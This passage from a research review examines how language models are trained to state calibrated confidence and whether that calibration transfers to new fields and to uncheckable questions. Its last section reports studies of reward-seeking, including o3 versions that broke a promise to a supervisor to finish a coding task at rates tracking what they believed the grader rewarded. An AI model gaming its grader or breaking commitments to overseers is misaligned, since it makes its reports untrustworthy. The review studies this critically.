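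### Is agreement a good target?

Agreement between samples is an appealing training signal because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several signals and finds that agreement had about twice the discrimination of stated confidence but took roughly ten times the computation. Fine-tuning can remove the need for most of that extra computation. After training on all three sets, GPT-4.1-mini's single stated confidence number had an AUC of 0.67 on college-level questions, 0.77 on mathematics and 0.86 on trivia. Agreement among ten samples had scored 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79.

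Raw agreement is poorly calibrated, however, because the model often repeats the same wrong answer. Treated as a probability, it had an ECE of 0.32 on the college-level test questions, 0.33 on mathematics and 0.16 on trivia. The third training step corrects for this by converting agreement into observed accuracy.

The conversion from agreement to accuracy is learned in the trained fields, so it could mislead in a new one. Eight matching answers out of ten may mean 35% accuracy on hard college-level questions and much higher accuracy on easy ones. A model that applies the rate from hard questions to easy ones will be underconfident, which is probably the direction of the error on TruthfulQA. Learning the conversion also requires known answers, so only the measurement of agreement could extend to questions whose answers can't be checked.

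*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out another limit of agreement, which is that repeated sampling can confidently reproduce a shared error. If a model has learned a popular myth, all ten samples may repeat it. The model still got most of the questions right on TruthfulQA, which is built around such myths, and the caution it had learned on hard questions seems to have mattered more than the risk of overconfidence from shared errors.

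Whether the method works can also depend on the choice of training examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on trivia. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the model's ten sampled answers were correct, so setting it required knowing the right answer. The preregistered training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right. That left almost no examples of low confidence, and AUC on new trivia fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

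Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, and AUC rose to 0.77. Training on the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions left AUC at 0.50, so the model had not just learned a style of answering. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test not used in training, AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. This second attempt was exploratory, and it produced good discrimination but poor calibration. The model's stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95%, but its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%.

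### Two ways of asking

Every result so far concerns confidence in a single answer. Steyvers and colleagues also used a second format, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. They trained the model by labelling the question with the higher agreement as the right choice. The model doesn't state a number in this format, so a general tendency to state high or low confidence can't affect its choice.

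If both formats relied on the same skill, training on either should improve performance on the other. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results in the new fields, in the order TruthfulQA, medicine and law. The last column is the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with higher agreement. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Training | ECE, single answers | AUC, single answers | Correct choice between two questions |
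|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.23, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.71, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.67, 0.55 |
| Single answers | 0.18, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.50 |
| Choosing between questions | 0.13, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.58 | 0.68, 0.75, 0.58 |
| Both | 0.13, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.76, 0.79, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.78, 0.71 |

Each kind of training improved its own format, even in new fields, but did little for the other. Training the model to choose between questions did not improve calibration, which is unsurprising because that training never showed it a number. More surprisingly, it also did not improve discrimination, which needs only a better ranking. There were exceptions. For instance, after training on single answers, the model more often picked the medical question it went on to answer correctly (0.74 of the relevant pairs, up from 0.66). Similarly, the Canadian analysts' gains on ranges and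 on true-or-false questions were uncorrelated.

Training on both formats helped more widely. Across the three new fields combined, the AUC for single answers rose from 0.73 with single-answer training to 0.76 with joint training, and the score for choosing between questions rose from 0.67 with comparison training to 0.73 with joint training. Both gains were statistically significant. Joint training used both sets of examples, so some of the benefit may have come from more training rather than the mixture. Joint training also left the error on TruthfulQA above its original level.

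Llama 3.1 70B showed the same lack of transfer between formats. Joint training raised its AUC for single answers from 0.70 to 0.74 but didn't help it choose between questions, where it scored 0.66, compared with 0.69 after comparison training alone.

Llama was also better calibrated than GPT-4.1-mini in two of the new fields. With single-answer training, its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 in medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 in law. This may be partly because Llama's training questions were closer in difficulty to those tests. It got about 45% of the questions right across the three training sets, compared with GPT-4.1-mini's 34%, and it got 62% right in medicine and 52% in law. On TruthfulQA, where Llama got 82% right, it was no better calibrated than GPT-4.1-mini.

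### One inner signal or separate routines

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned the two formats as separate routines, and that joint training pushed them toward partly shared representations of uncertainty. Alternatively, a model may already have one signal of its own uncertainty, and each kind of training may teach it only how to turn that signal into a particular output. Stone and Opel suggested a similar division in people, between forming a judgement and expressing it as a number.

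Lin and colleagues found early, tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had some information about its likely errors before fine-tuning. It was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after full fine-tuning. Fifty examples seem too few for a model to learn from scratch which sums it tends to get wrong, but they might be enough for it to learn what to report.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal inside models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, without any calibration training. They found that the model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result at the line break just after the answer, and retrieves that result when the prompt asks for a confidence. When they inserted the stored state from a low-confidence answer after a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, though the question and answer had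 not changed. The stored state also explained differences in confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not.

This could explain why training did not transfer between the formats. In the single-answer format, the model states its confidence after answering, when the stored evaluation exists. In the other format, it picks one of two questions before answering either, so it must judge from the questions alone. Training it to read out a stored evaluation would then help little, even if the model had only one such signal. A simple test would be to have the model answer both questions before choosing.

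Training with a different comparison format did transfer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to judge which of two written solutions to a mathematics problem was more trustworthy. The models then had ordinary mathematics training, including reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Afterwards they were better at declining questions that had no proper answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model, a combined measure of how many such questions it declined and how often it was right to decline was 5.6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than with the mathematics training alone. In this format the model evaluated completed reasoning, as it does when it judges its own answer. But Li and colleagues also used about 70,000 comparisons, whereas the other study used 2,000 pairs per question set,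 and they measured refusals rather than stated probabilities.

Other evidence supports a signal that is only partly shared. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal features in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, that produce hedging words such as "perhaps". Changing these features also changed the model's numerical confidence and its willingness to answer, which suggests that these ways of expressing uncertainty share at least part of a mechanism.

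*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Inside the model, information about commitment was almost independent of information about correctness. A model could therefore express the same degree of commitment in words, numbers and refusals, and still be badly calibrated in all three. Fine-tuning on observed accuracy may work by making stated confidence track correctness more closely, but the model learns that relationship from the training questions, and it may be weaker in another field.

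## Language models trained in one field and tested in others

The models in the previous section learned from written examples that paired each answer with a confidence. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used it to train a model to forecast world events, the nearest AI counterpart to the Good Judgment Project. They then tested the model's calibration on science and general facts, which the project never did with its volunteers.

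The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. There are no options to choose from, so the model must give a name and the probability that it is right.

### Rewarding both accuracy and calibration

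A model that gives its answer a probability of q scores 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. An answer given at 90% therefore scores 0.99 or −0.81, and one given at 10% scores 0.19 or −0.01.

If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average score is 2pq − q². This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

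This score barely rewards the model for improving on hard questions. If more reasoning raises its chance of being right from 5% to 10%, its average score rises by only 0.0075. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They therefore added one point for every right answer, so that the same improvement raises the average score by 0.0575. The model still scores best by stating its actual chance of being right, because the extra point doesn't depend on the probability it states. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's probabilities became so poor that it would have scored better by stating 0% every time.

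### Keeping the answers out of the training

A model can learn forecasting from past events only if nothing reveals their outcomes. Chandak and colleagues trained on questions up to April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3, and tested on 302 questions from May to August 2025. The test questions came from different news outlets, so learning patterns specific to one outlet's reporting would not help.

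The model could read related news, but only from stored monthly snapshots and only up to a month before the answer became known. A search engine would have been more likely to expose the model to later information, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect the ranking of results.

The questions themselves also leaked answers, with more than 40% of those selected containing the answer in their text. A second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search removed the rest. Training without this step made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways instead of reasoning about the event. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, presents this careful selection as one of its main findings. In the end, the researchers kept about 7% of the 745,000 questions generated.

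### What carried over from the news

Chandak and colleagues tested the trained model on SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (the college-level questions that Steyvers and colleagues used for training). Calibration improved on all three, although the training contained only forecasts. Chandak and colleagues report the gains as relative improvements, which don't show whether the remaining errors were overconfidence or underconfidence.

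A bias shift could have produced all three gains if the untrained model was overconfident enough on each set of questions. Neither of Chandak and colleagues' two main measures, accuracy and the score described above, isolates discrimination. They suggest that the model could give fewer false answers by replying "I do not know" whenever its stated probability is below 10%. This rule requires discrimination, because a model that gives every answer the same probability would answer either every question or none.

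Their results on forecasts allow a partial check. The score equals accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score. In a smaller experiment with only open-ended training questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086, so the Brier score fell from 0.202 to 0.138. Assigning 22.4% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.174. The trained model did better, so it could tell likely answers from unlikely ones to some extent. But it may have had this ability before training. If the untrained model discriminated equally well, a typical gap of 29 points or more between its confidence and its accuracy would account for its higher Brier score. GPT-4.1-mini's calibration errors before training were often larger than that.

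Another version of the model first learned to imitate forecasts by a different model, Grok-3-Mini, and then received the same reinforcement learning. It was more accurate and much better calibrated but scored slightly lower. Since accuracy, calibration and discrimination all raise the score, this version almost certainly discriminated less well.

Even within forecasting, skill gained on one question format did not carry over well to the other. After training on yes-or-no questions alone, the score on open-ended ones reached only 0.004, compared with 0.086 after open-ended training. Open-ended training didn't improve performance on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so the final training also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The Canadian analysts and the models that Steyvers and colleagues trained showed a similar separation between formats.

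### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two Cohere models (7 billion and 30 billion parameters) on 30,000 mathematics problems and measured their calibration and discrimination in other fields.

Each model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first number can reflect only how hard the problem looks, so the training compares it with the model's success rate over several attempts at that problem. The second number is compared with whether the specific answer is right. The model also earns a point for a right answer. The table shows the second number before and after the calibration training.

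| Model and questions | Share right after training | ECE before, after | AUC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics (trained) | 78% | 0.208, 0.028 | 0.644, 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA-Diamond | 38% | 0.419, 0.093 | 0.584, 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276, 0.082 | 0.763, 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720, 0.296 | 0.592, 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics (trained) | 82% | 0.137, 0.022 | 0.609, 0.797 |
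| 30B, GPQA-Diamond | 58% | 0.248, 0.025 | 0.626, 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298, 0.111 | 0.597, 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887, 0.399 | 0.583, 0.673 |

Calibration improved in every new field. In every case except the smaller model on TriviaQA, it improved by more than it would have if the model's confidence had been lowered everywhere by the amount it was overconfident in mathematics. Before the training, the smaller model was about 21 points overconfident in mathematics. Lowering its confidence by 21 points everywhere would have left it about 21 points overconfident in science, but after the training its error there was 9 points.

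The models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty. After training, the smaller model's average confidence was at least 75% in mathematics and at most 48% in science, while its accuracy was 40 points lower in science. Its sensitivity ratio was therefore at least about .7, and the larger model's was at least .8, compared with .37 for the untrained people in Oregon.

In science, training cut the smaller model's calibration error by more than three-quarters but did not improve its discrimination. Its overall confidence moved closer to its low accuracy, but it got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have received by stating 38% confidence every time. Using its confidence to choose which science answers to check would therefore work almost no better than before training. The larger model improved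 on both measures.

Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA. They answered only 5% of the questions correctly, and the smaller model's average confidence must have been around 35%. Mathematics was the easiest of the four sets for both models, so the experiment doesn't show whether their confidence would rise enough in an easier field.

### Other ways of training on the same problems

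Finlay and colleagues also trained versions of the models on the same mathematics problems while rewarding only right answers. The larger model then stated about 99% confidence on all four sets, including SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time. Its calibration error in science rose from 0.25 to 0.40. Ordinary training for accuracy can therefore make a model overconfident in fields the training didn't cover.

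In another version, a simplified form of an earlier method, the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. The larger model was almost perfectly calibrated in mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.023, but its AUC was 0.51, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

| Questions | Share right | ECE | Average confidence implied |
|---|---|---|---|
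| Mathematics (trained) | 83% | 0.023 | 81% to 85% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61% | 0.190 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.183 | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.756 | 80% |

The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy in the new fields, assuming that the errors there were overconfidence. The model seems to have learned to state about 80% confidence whatever the question. Its calibration in mathematics alone would have made it look as good as the version that states its confidence twice.

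Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the first number was a prediction for the single attempt and the second was a prediction for the overall success rate. The smaller model was as well calibrated in mathematics as before (an error of 0.024 with the swapped targets against 0.028 with the original ones). It was worse calibrated in science (0.123 against 0.093), on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). They suggest, but have not directly tested, that predicting the success rate before reasoning teaches a model to detect signs of difficulty in the question itself, which could be useful in any field.

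### Estimators that read another model's answers

Researchers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second program to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. An external estimator uses the question and the answer, while an internal one uses signals from inside the answering model. Neither needs the answering model to state its confidence.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an external estimator on 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The questions came from 20 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, professional work, charts and photographs. On new questions from these benchmarks, the estimator's AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the answering models' stated confidence.

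To test transfer, Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks out of the training and tested on them, repeating this four times so that each benchmark was left out once. AUC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. Discrimination seems to have transferred almost completely, but there are two reasons for caution.

Training often included benchmarks similar to the excluded ones. When MathVerse was excluded, training still included two other sets of mathematics problems with pictures. The text and picture versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were never excluded together. The results therefore show transfer to new benchmarks more clearly than to new fields.

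AUC also rises when a test mixes easy and hard benchmarks. In one of the four rounds, the share of right answers on the excluded benchmarks ranged from 17% to 88%. Ranking the answers only by their benchmark's share of right answers would give an AUC of about 0.80, compared with the estimator's 0.885. Recognizing that a whole set of questions is hard is useful, and the estimator had to do it without having seen those benchmarks. But Finlay and colleagues' smaller model had the same kind of knowledge in science, and it doesn't help a user whose questions all come from one field. Within single benchmarks, including ones used in training, AUC averaged 0.793. It was 0.653 on GPQA and 0.557 on the picture version of Humanity's Last Exam.

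The estimator can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, as well as recognize hard questions. Hayes and colleagues tested it on 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Among answers to the same question, it ranked right above wrong with an AUC of 0.726, compared with 0.5 for a program that ignored the answers. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" made little difference, so the rankings were not based only on hesitant language.

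Performance did drop on a more distant task. Hayes and colleagues used the estimator to judge whether computer-generated images matched their descriptions, which it had not been trained to do. Its AUC was 0.736, and rose to about 0.95 after further training on the task.

The estimator's calibration transferred less well than its discrimination. On answers from four models it had not trained on, its AUC was about 0.81, but its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Hayes and colleagues then used 100 answers of known correctness from each model to convert the estimator's scores into observed success rates. The average calibration error on the remaining answers fell from 0.26 to about 0.06.

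### Estimators that use signals from inside

AI agents work through many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimated an agent's chance of success from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word it writes. They summarised these probabilities in 48 measurements for each task, including the model's confidence at the first and last steps and the change between them. A simple formula converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of success.

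The table compares two estimators on the same tasks, one trained on different tasks and the other trained directly on these. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred and direct | AUC, transferred and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070, 0.082 | 0.732, 0.729 |
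| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064, 0.055 | 0.681, 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304, 0.102 | 0.629, 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Competition mathematics | 0.081, 0.048 | 0.792, 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028, 0.055 | 0.689, 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504, 0.031 | 0.645, 0.644 |

An estimator trained on factual questions did as well on other factual questions as one trained on them directly, but it did poorly on graduate science by both measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked answers as well as an estimator trained on that exam, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points. The published Brier scores suggest that the agent got only about a tenth of the exam questions right, and the estimator had been trained on much easier ones.

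Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a different style of reasoning on multiple-choice questions, but a difference in difficulty explains it better. A difference in difficulty can make all the probabilities too high without changing their ranking, and the ranking did not change. A different style of reasoning would more likely have changed it.

They then trained an estimator on seven sets of tasks combined and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require planning and tools. Using all 48 measurements, the estimator had an ECE of 0.128 and an AUC of 0.636, compared with about 0.26 and 0.62 when trained on a single set. A version that used only the more useful measurements did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.118 and an AUC of 0.647. The best estimator trained on GAIA itself had a worse ECE, 0.142, but a better AUC, 0.686.

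So the gain was almost entirely in calibration. Even the best version trained on other tasks had a Brier score of 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Its probabilities were about right on average, but they were little help in identifying which tasks had failed.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, based on the model's internal activity after answering. Kale then trained a second formula to predict the probe's estimate from the activity before answering. If this works, a system can judge whether a question is worth attempting without generating the full answer.

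The probes clearly improved on what the models stated. On factual questions, reading the activity after the answer lowered the ECE by 0.17 and raised the AUC by 0.10. Kale used nine datasets in three domains (factual recall, logic and mathematics), but mainly reports that the second formula transfers between datasets in the same domain. This leaves open whether a formula trained on factual questions would work in mathematics.

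Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. This sensible control keeps large differences in difficulty from being mistaken for differences in subject. But it also removes the problem that ruined calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, so the estimator might do worse on unselected questions.

### Does variety explain the differences?

These studies differ in what they trained, how varied the training was and how far the test lay from it.

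| Study | Training | Test | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | A model, on varied news forecasts | Facts, science and college-level questions | Improved | Not isolated by the main measures |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | A model, on mathematics | Graduate science | Much improved | Unchanged |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | A model, on mathematics | Graduate science | Much improved | Improved |
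| Hayes and colleagues | An external estimator, on 15 benchmarks | Five other benchmarks | AUC only | Almost no loss |
| Hayes and colleagues | An external estimator, on seven models | Four other models | Poor until corrected | Small loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | An internal estimator, on MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | Very poor | No loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | An internal estimator, on seven sets of tasks | GAIA | Better than direct training | Some loss |
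| Kale | An internal estimator, on one domain | Other datasets in that domain | Transfer reported | Transfer reported |

Varied training might help because a rule that works in only one field earns little reward when the training covers many. Chandak and colleagues chose to train on news partly for this reason. In their post *OpenForecaster*, they note that 81% of the questions in one popular forecasting benchmark are about sport, and that a model trained on them would probably learn tricks specific to sport.

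The GAIA result is the most direct support, since training on seven sources instead of one halved the calibration error. But pooling sources can reduce this error without teaching anything general. Suppose 90% of answers are right in one field, 10% in another and 50% in a third. An estimator that learned only the average success rate of its training data would be 40 points off in the third field after training on either of the first two alone, but perfectly calibrated after training on equal amounts of both. The small gain in AUC suggests that much of the benefit on GAIA came from this kind of averaging. The combined training also had more examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

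Hayes and colleagues found that variety in the answering models also improved discrimination. An estimator trained on four strong models had an average AUC of 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding answers from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more models raised it to 0.814. Judging by the final estimator's training counts, GPT-5-mini's answers would have enlarged the training set by only about a quarter, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the first increase. But several of the unseen models were also small and weak, so the new answers may have helped because they resembled the test answers rather than because they added variety.

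Other results fit the hypothesis badly. Finlay and colleagues trained on a single subject and got large improvements in science and trivia. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, yet the estimator trained on it was off by 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini jointly on three sets of questions, and its calibration on TruthfulQA still got worse.

A wide range of difficulty may matter more for calibration than a wide range of subjects. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems that a small model had solved between 0% and 70% of the time, so a model could learn from mathematics alone to recognize questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Their models were worst calibrated on SimpleQA, where they answered correctly far less often than on the mathematics test. Their confidence fell, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. Steyvers and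 colleagues' model was underconfident on TruthfulQA, because its confidence rose too little on questions that were much easier than those it was trained on.

Range of difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. The model that gave about 80% confidence on everything, the model that adjusted its confidence, and the version with swapped targets all trained on the same mathematics problems. Changing what the model was rewarded for predicting made a large difference even though the questions stayed the same.

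Discrimination seems to depend on something else. It held up on Humanity's Last Exam even though calibration collapsed. In science, Finlay and colleagues' smaller model recovered its calibration, but its discrimination did not improve. Correcting for difficulty changes how high the probabilities are, whereas ranking answers within a field requires signs of error that mean the same thing there as in training. A small model may have few such signs when it attempts graduate science.

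None of these studies varied subject and difficulty separately. A suitable experiment would train four versions of one model on the same number of questions with the same average success rate. Two versions would train on one subject and two on ten. In each pair, one version would get questions of similar difficulty and the other a mixture of very easy and very hard ones. The researchers would then test all four in new fields, some easier and some harder than anything in the training. If variety of subject matters more, both versions trained on ten subjects should be better calibrated. If range of difficulty matters more, the version trained on one subject with mixed difficulty should be better calibrated than the version trained on ten subjects with similar difficulty.

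## From checkable to uncheckable questions in AI systems

A laboratory might ask a model whether a safety method will still work on much more capable systems. A government might ask one how a treaty signed now will affect the climate in 2150. Nobody can score the answers in time to use them, so trusting the model's stated confidence requires an argument:

1. The model is well calibrated on checkable questions.
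2. Uncheckable questions resemble the checkable ones in whatever affects how often the model is right at a given level of confidence.
3. Therefore the model is well calibrated on uncheckable questions too.

Researchers can test whether a model is calibrated on checkable questions, and some trained models come close. It is harder to show that uncheckable questions resemble checkable ones, because no score on checkable questions measures that resemblance.

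Suppose a model answers 1,000 checkable and 1,000 uncheckable questions, all at 80% confidence. It gets 800 of the checkable questions right and 600 of the uncheckable ones, though nobody knows the second figure. Its calibration error is zero on the checkable questions, with a Brier score of 0.16. It is 20 points overconfident on the uncheckable questions, and its Brier score of 0.28 there is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Its scores on the checkable questions would be the same if it got 80% or 95% of the uncheckable ones right. Testing it on 100,000 checkable questions would reduce the standard error of its success rate on them from 1.3 points to 0.13, but would provide no more information about its accuracy on the uncheckable questions.

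An error of this size can turn a good decision into a bad one. If a company gains $1 million when an answer is right and loses $2 million when it is wrong, acting on answers that are right 80% of the time earns an average of $400,000 per answer. If the answers are right only 60% of the time, the company loses an average of $200,000 per answer.

Checkable and uncheckable questions don't have to be perfectly alike. Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on checkable questions. If its success rate at that confidence is within 5 points of this on uncheckable questions, its calibration there is off by at most 5 points. But we need a reason to expect the difference to be that small.

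### How the questions may differ

Checkable questions may be easier than uncheckable ones, because test sets tend to leave out questions that nobody has been able to answer. Models adjust their confidence to difficulty, but usually too little. The smaller model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics had a sensitivity ratio of at least about .7. Suppose a model with a ratio of .7 is calibrated on questions where it gets 80% right, then moves to questions where it gets 40% right. Its confidence would fall by only 28 points, to 52%, which is 12 points too high.

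Checkable forecasts also tend to be about the near future. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events from articles in its prompt. It answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. Articles written today name the candidates in next month's election but not the winner of an election in 2060. A test of near-term forecasts therefore includes many questions whose answers are mentioned in available articles, and such questions are rare for the distant future.

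Another difference is that test questions usually have a short answer that everyone accepts. The question of whether a patient would have survived under another treatment has no such answer, and for ethical questions it may be unclear what being right 80% of the time would mean. If human raters decide which answers count as right, the test measures how well the model predicts the raters' opinions.

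How much someone can infer from the trained cases depends on what they already know about the learner's errors. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, analyse an economic model in which a trainer corrects an agent in some situations. The correction changes the agent's bias, which also affects what it does in situations without training. This wider effect is valuable if the trainer knows which biases are possible and they include full alignment with the trainer. If the bias could take any form, that value disappears, and the trainer should choose training situations only to improve the agent's behaviour in them.

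Gao and Wolitzky don't discuss stated confidence, but the same reasoning applies. If an AI model is 20 points overconfident in every field, correcting it in chemistry can correct it everywhere. But if its error in one field puts no limit on its error in another, good calibration in chemistry is no evidence of good calibration in politics. In Gao and Wolitzky's theoretical model, the trainer's best policy is to over-correct in the trained situations, so that the bias shrinks further elsewhere. For confidence, that would mean training an AI model to say 70% when it is right 80% of the time. Such a policy can backfire, as the Canadian analysts' results show.

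### Errors with a common cause

A model's answers may also be right or wrong together, like the bridges built with one untested design method. Kadane and Lichtenstein show that a coherent judge, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, the judge should expect to be calibrated only if the events seem independent. This second result applies to events the judge considers exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any series of successes and failures depends only on how many successes it contains.

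Suppose a model bases a long series of answers about a new technology on one theory. If the theory is true, all the answers are right. If it is false, each has a 60% chance of being right. The model gives each case a 50% probability, so it correctly gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. But the share of right answers will be either 100% or about 60%. The model will therefore look either 20 points underconfident or about 20 points overconfident, and it can't predict which.

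The size of this problem depends on how closely the answers are connected. The chance that any two of them are both right is ½ × 1² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.68, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 if they were independent. The difference of 0.04 equals the variance of the long-run success rate, and its square root, 0.2, is the 20-point gap. The variance is zero only if the two probabilities are equal, so a judge without feedback needs the answers to be independent.

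Feedback would solve the problem quickly. A single wrong answer would show that the theory was false, and the model's stated confidence should then fall to 60%. After 20 right answers in a row, the odds would be about 27,000 to 1 in favour of the theory, and its stated confidence should rise to almost 100%. On uncheckable questions, the model would get no such feedback, so its stated confidence would stay at 80%.

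Independence is also a strong assumption. According to *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent, because learning that one of their confident answers was wrong would give them some reason to doubt the rest. Similarly, for the user of an AI system, if answers the model gives with 80% confidence might be right only 60% of the time in an unfamiliar field, the same doubt applies to every answer in that field. Relying on 100 of them therefore spreads the risk much less than relying on 100 unrelated answers would.

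### Learning to satisfy the scorer

How a model learned calibration may also limit where that calibration holds. A reward based on the Brier score is highest, on average, when a model reports the true probability. A model that estimates its chance of being right can therefore give the same numbers on scored questions as one that works out what the scorer will reward. Their numbers could differ when nobody is scoring, or when the scorer is a person who can't check the answer and prefers a confident one.

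Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

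They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was fine-tuned on any documents. So almost all of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

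These tasks did not ask for probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration training produces reward-seeking. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), part of a course project, did not find the effect when trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

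If a model does seek reward, training it on more kinds of question may not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets a high reward everywhere, so training has nothing to penalise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that a single goal that applies in all contexts might prevail because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances.

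In a simplified example, a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are in mathematics, a habit that works only in mathematics can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 subjects, that habit can be rewarded only 100 times, while a strategy that works in every subject can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

Predicting the scorer and estimating one's own chance of being right both work in every subject. Varied training should therefore weaken narrow habits, such as always saying 80% in mathematics, but it doesn't favour real self-assessment over predicting the scorer. Which of the two becomes stronger may depend on which is more common at the start and which the model learns faster. This weakens the case for variety as a remedy, because a model could pass a test in every new field using either method.

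### Are models more like good students or good test-takers?

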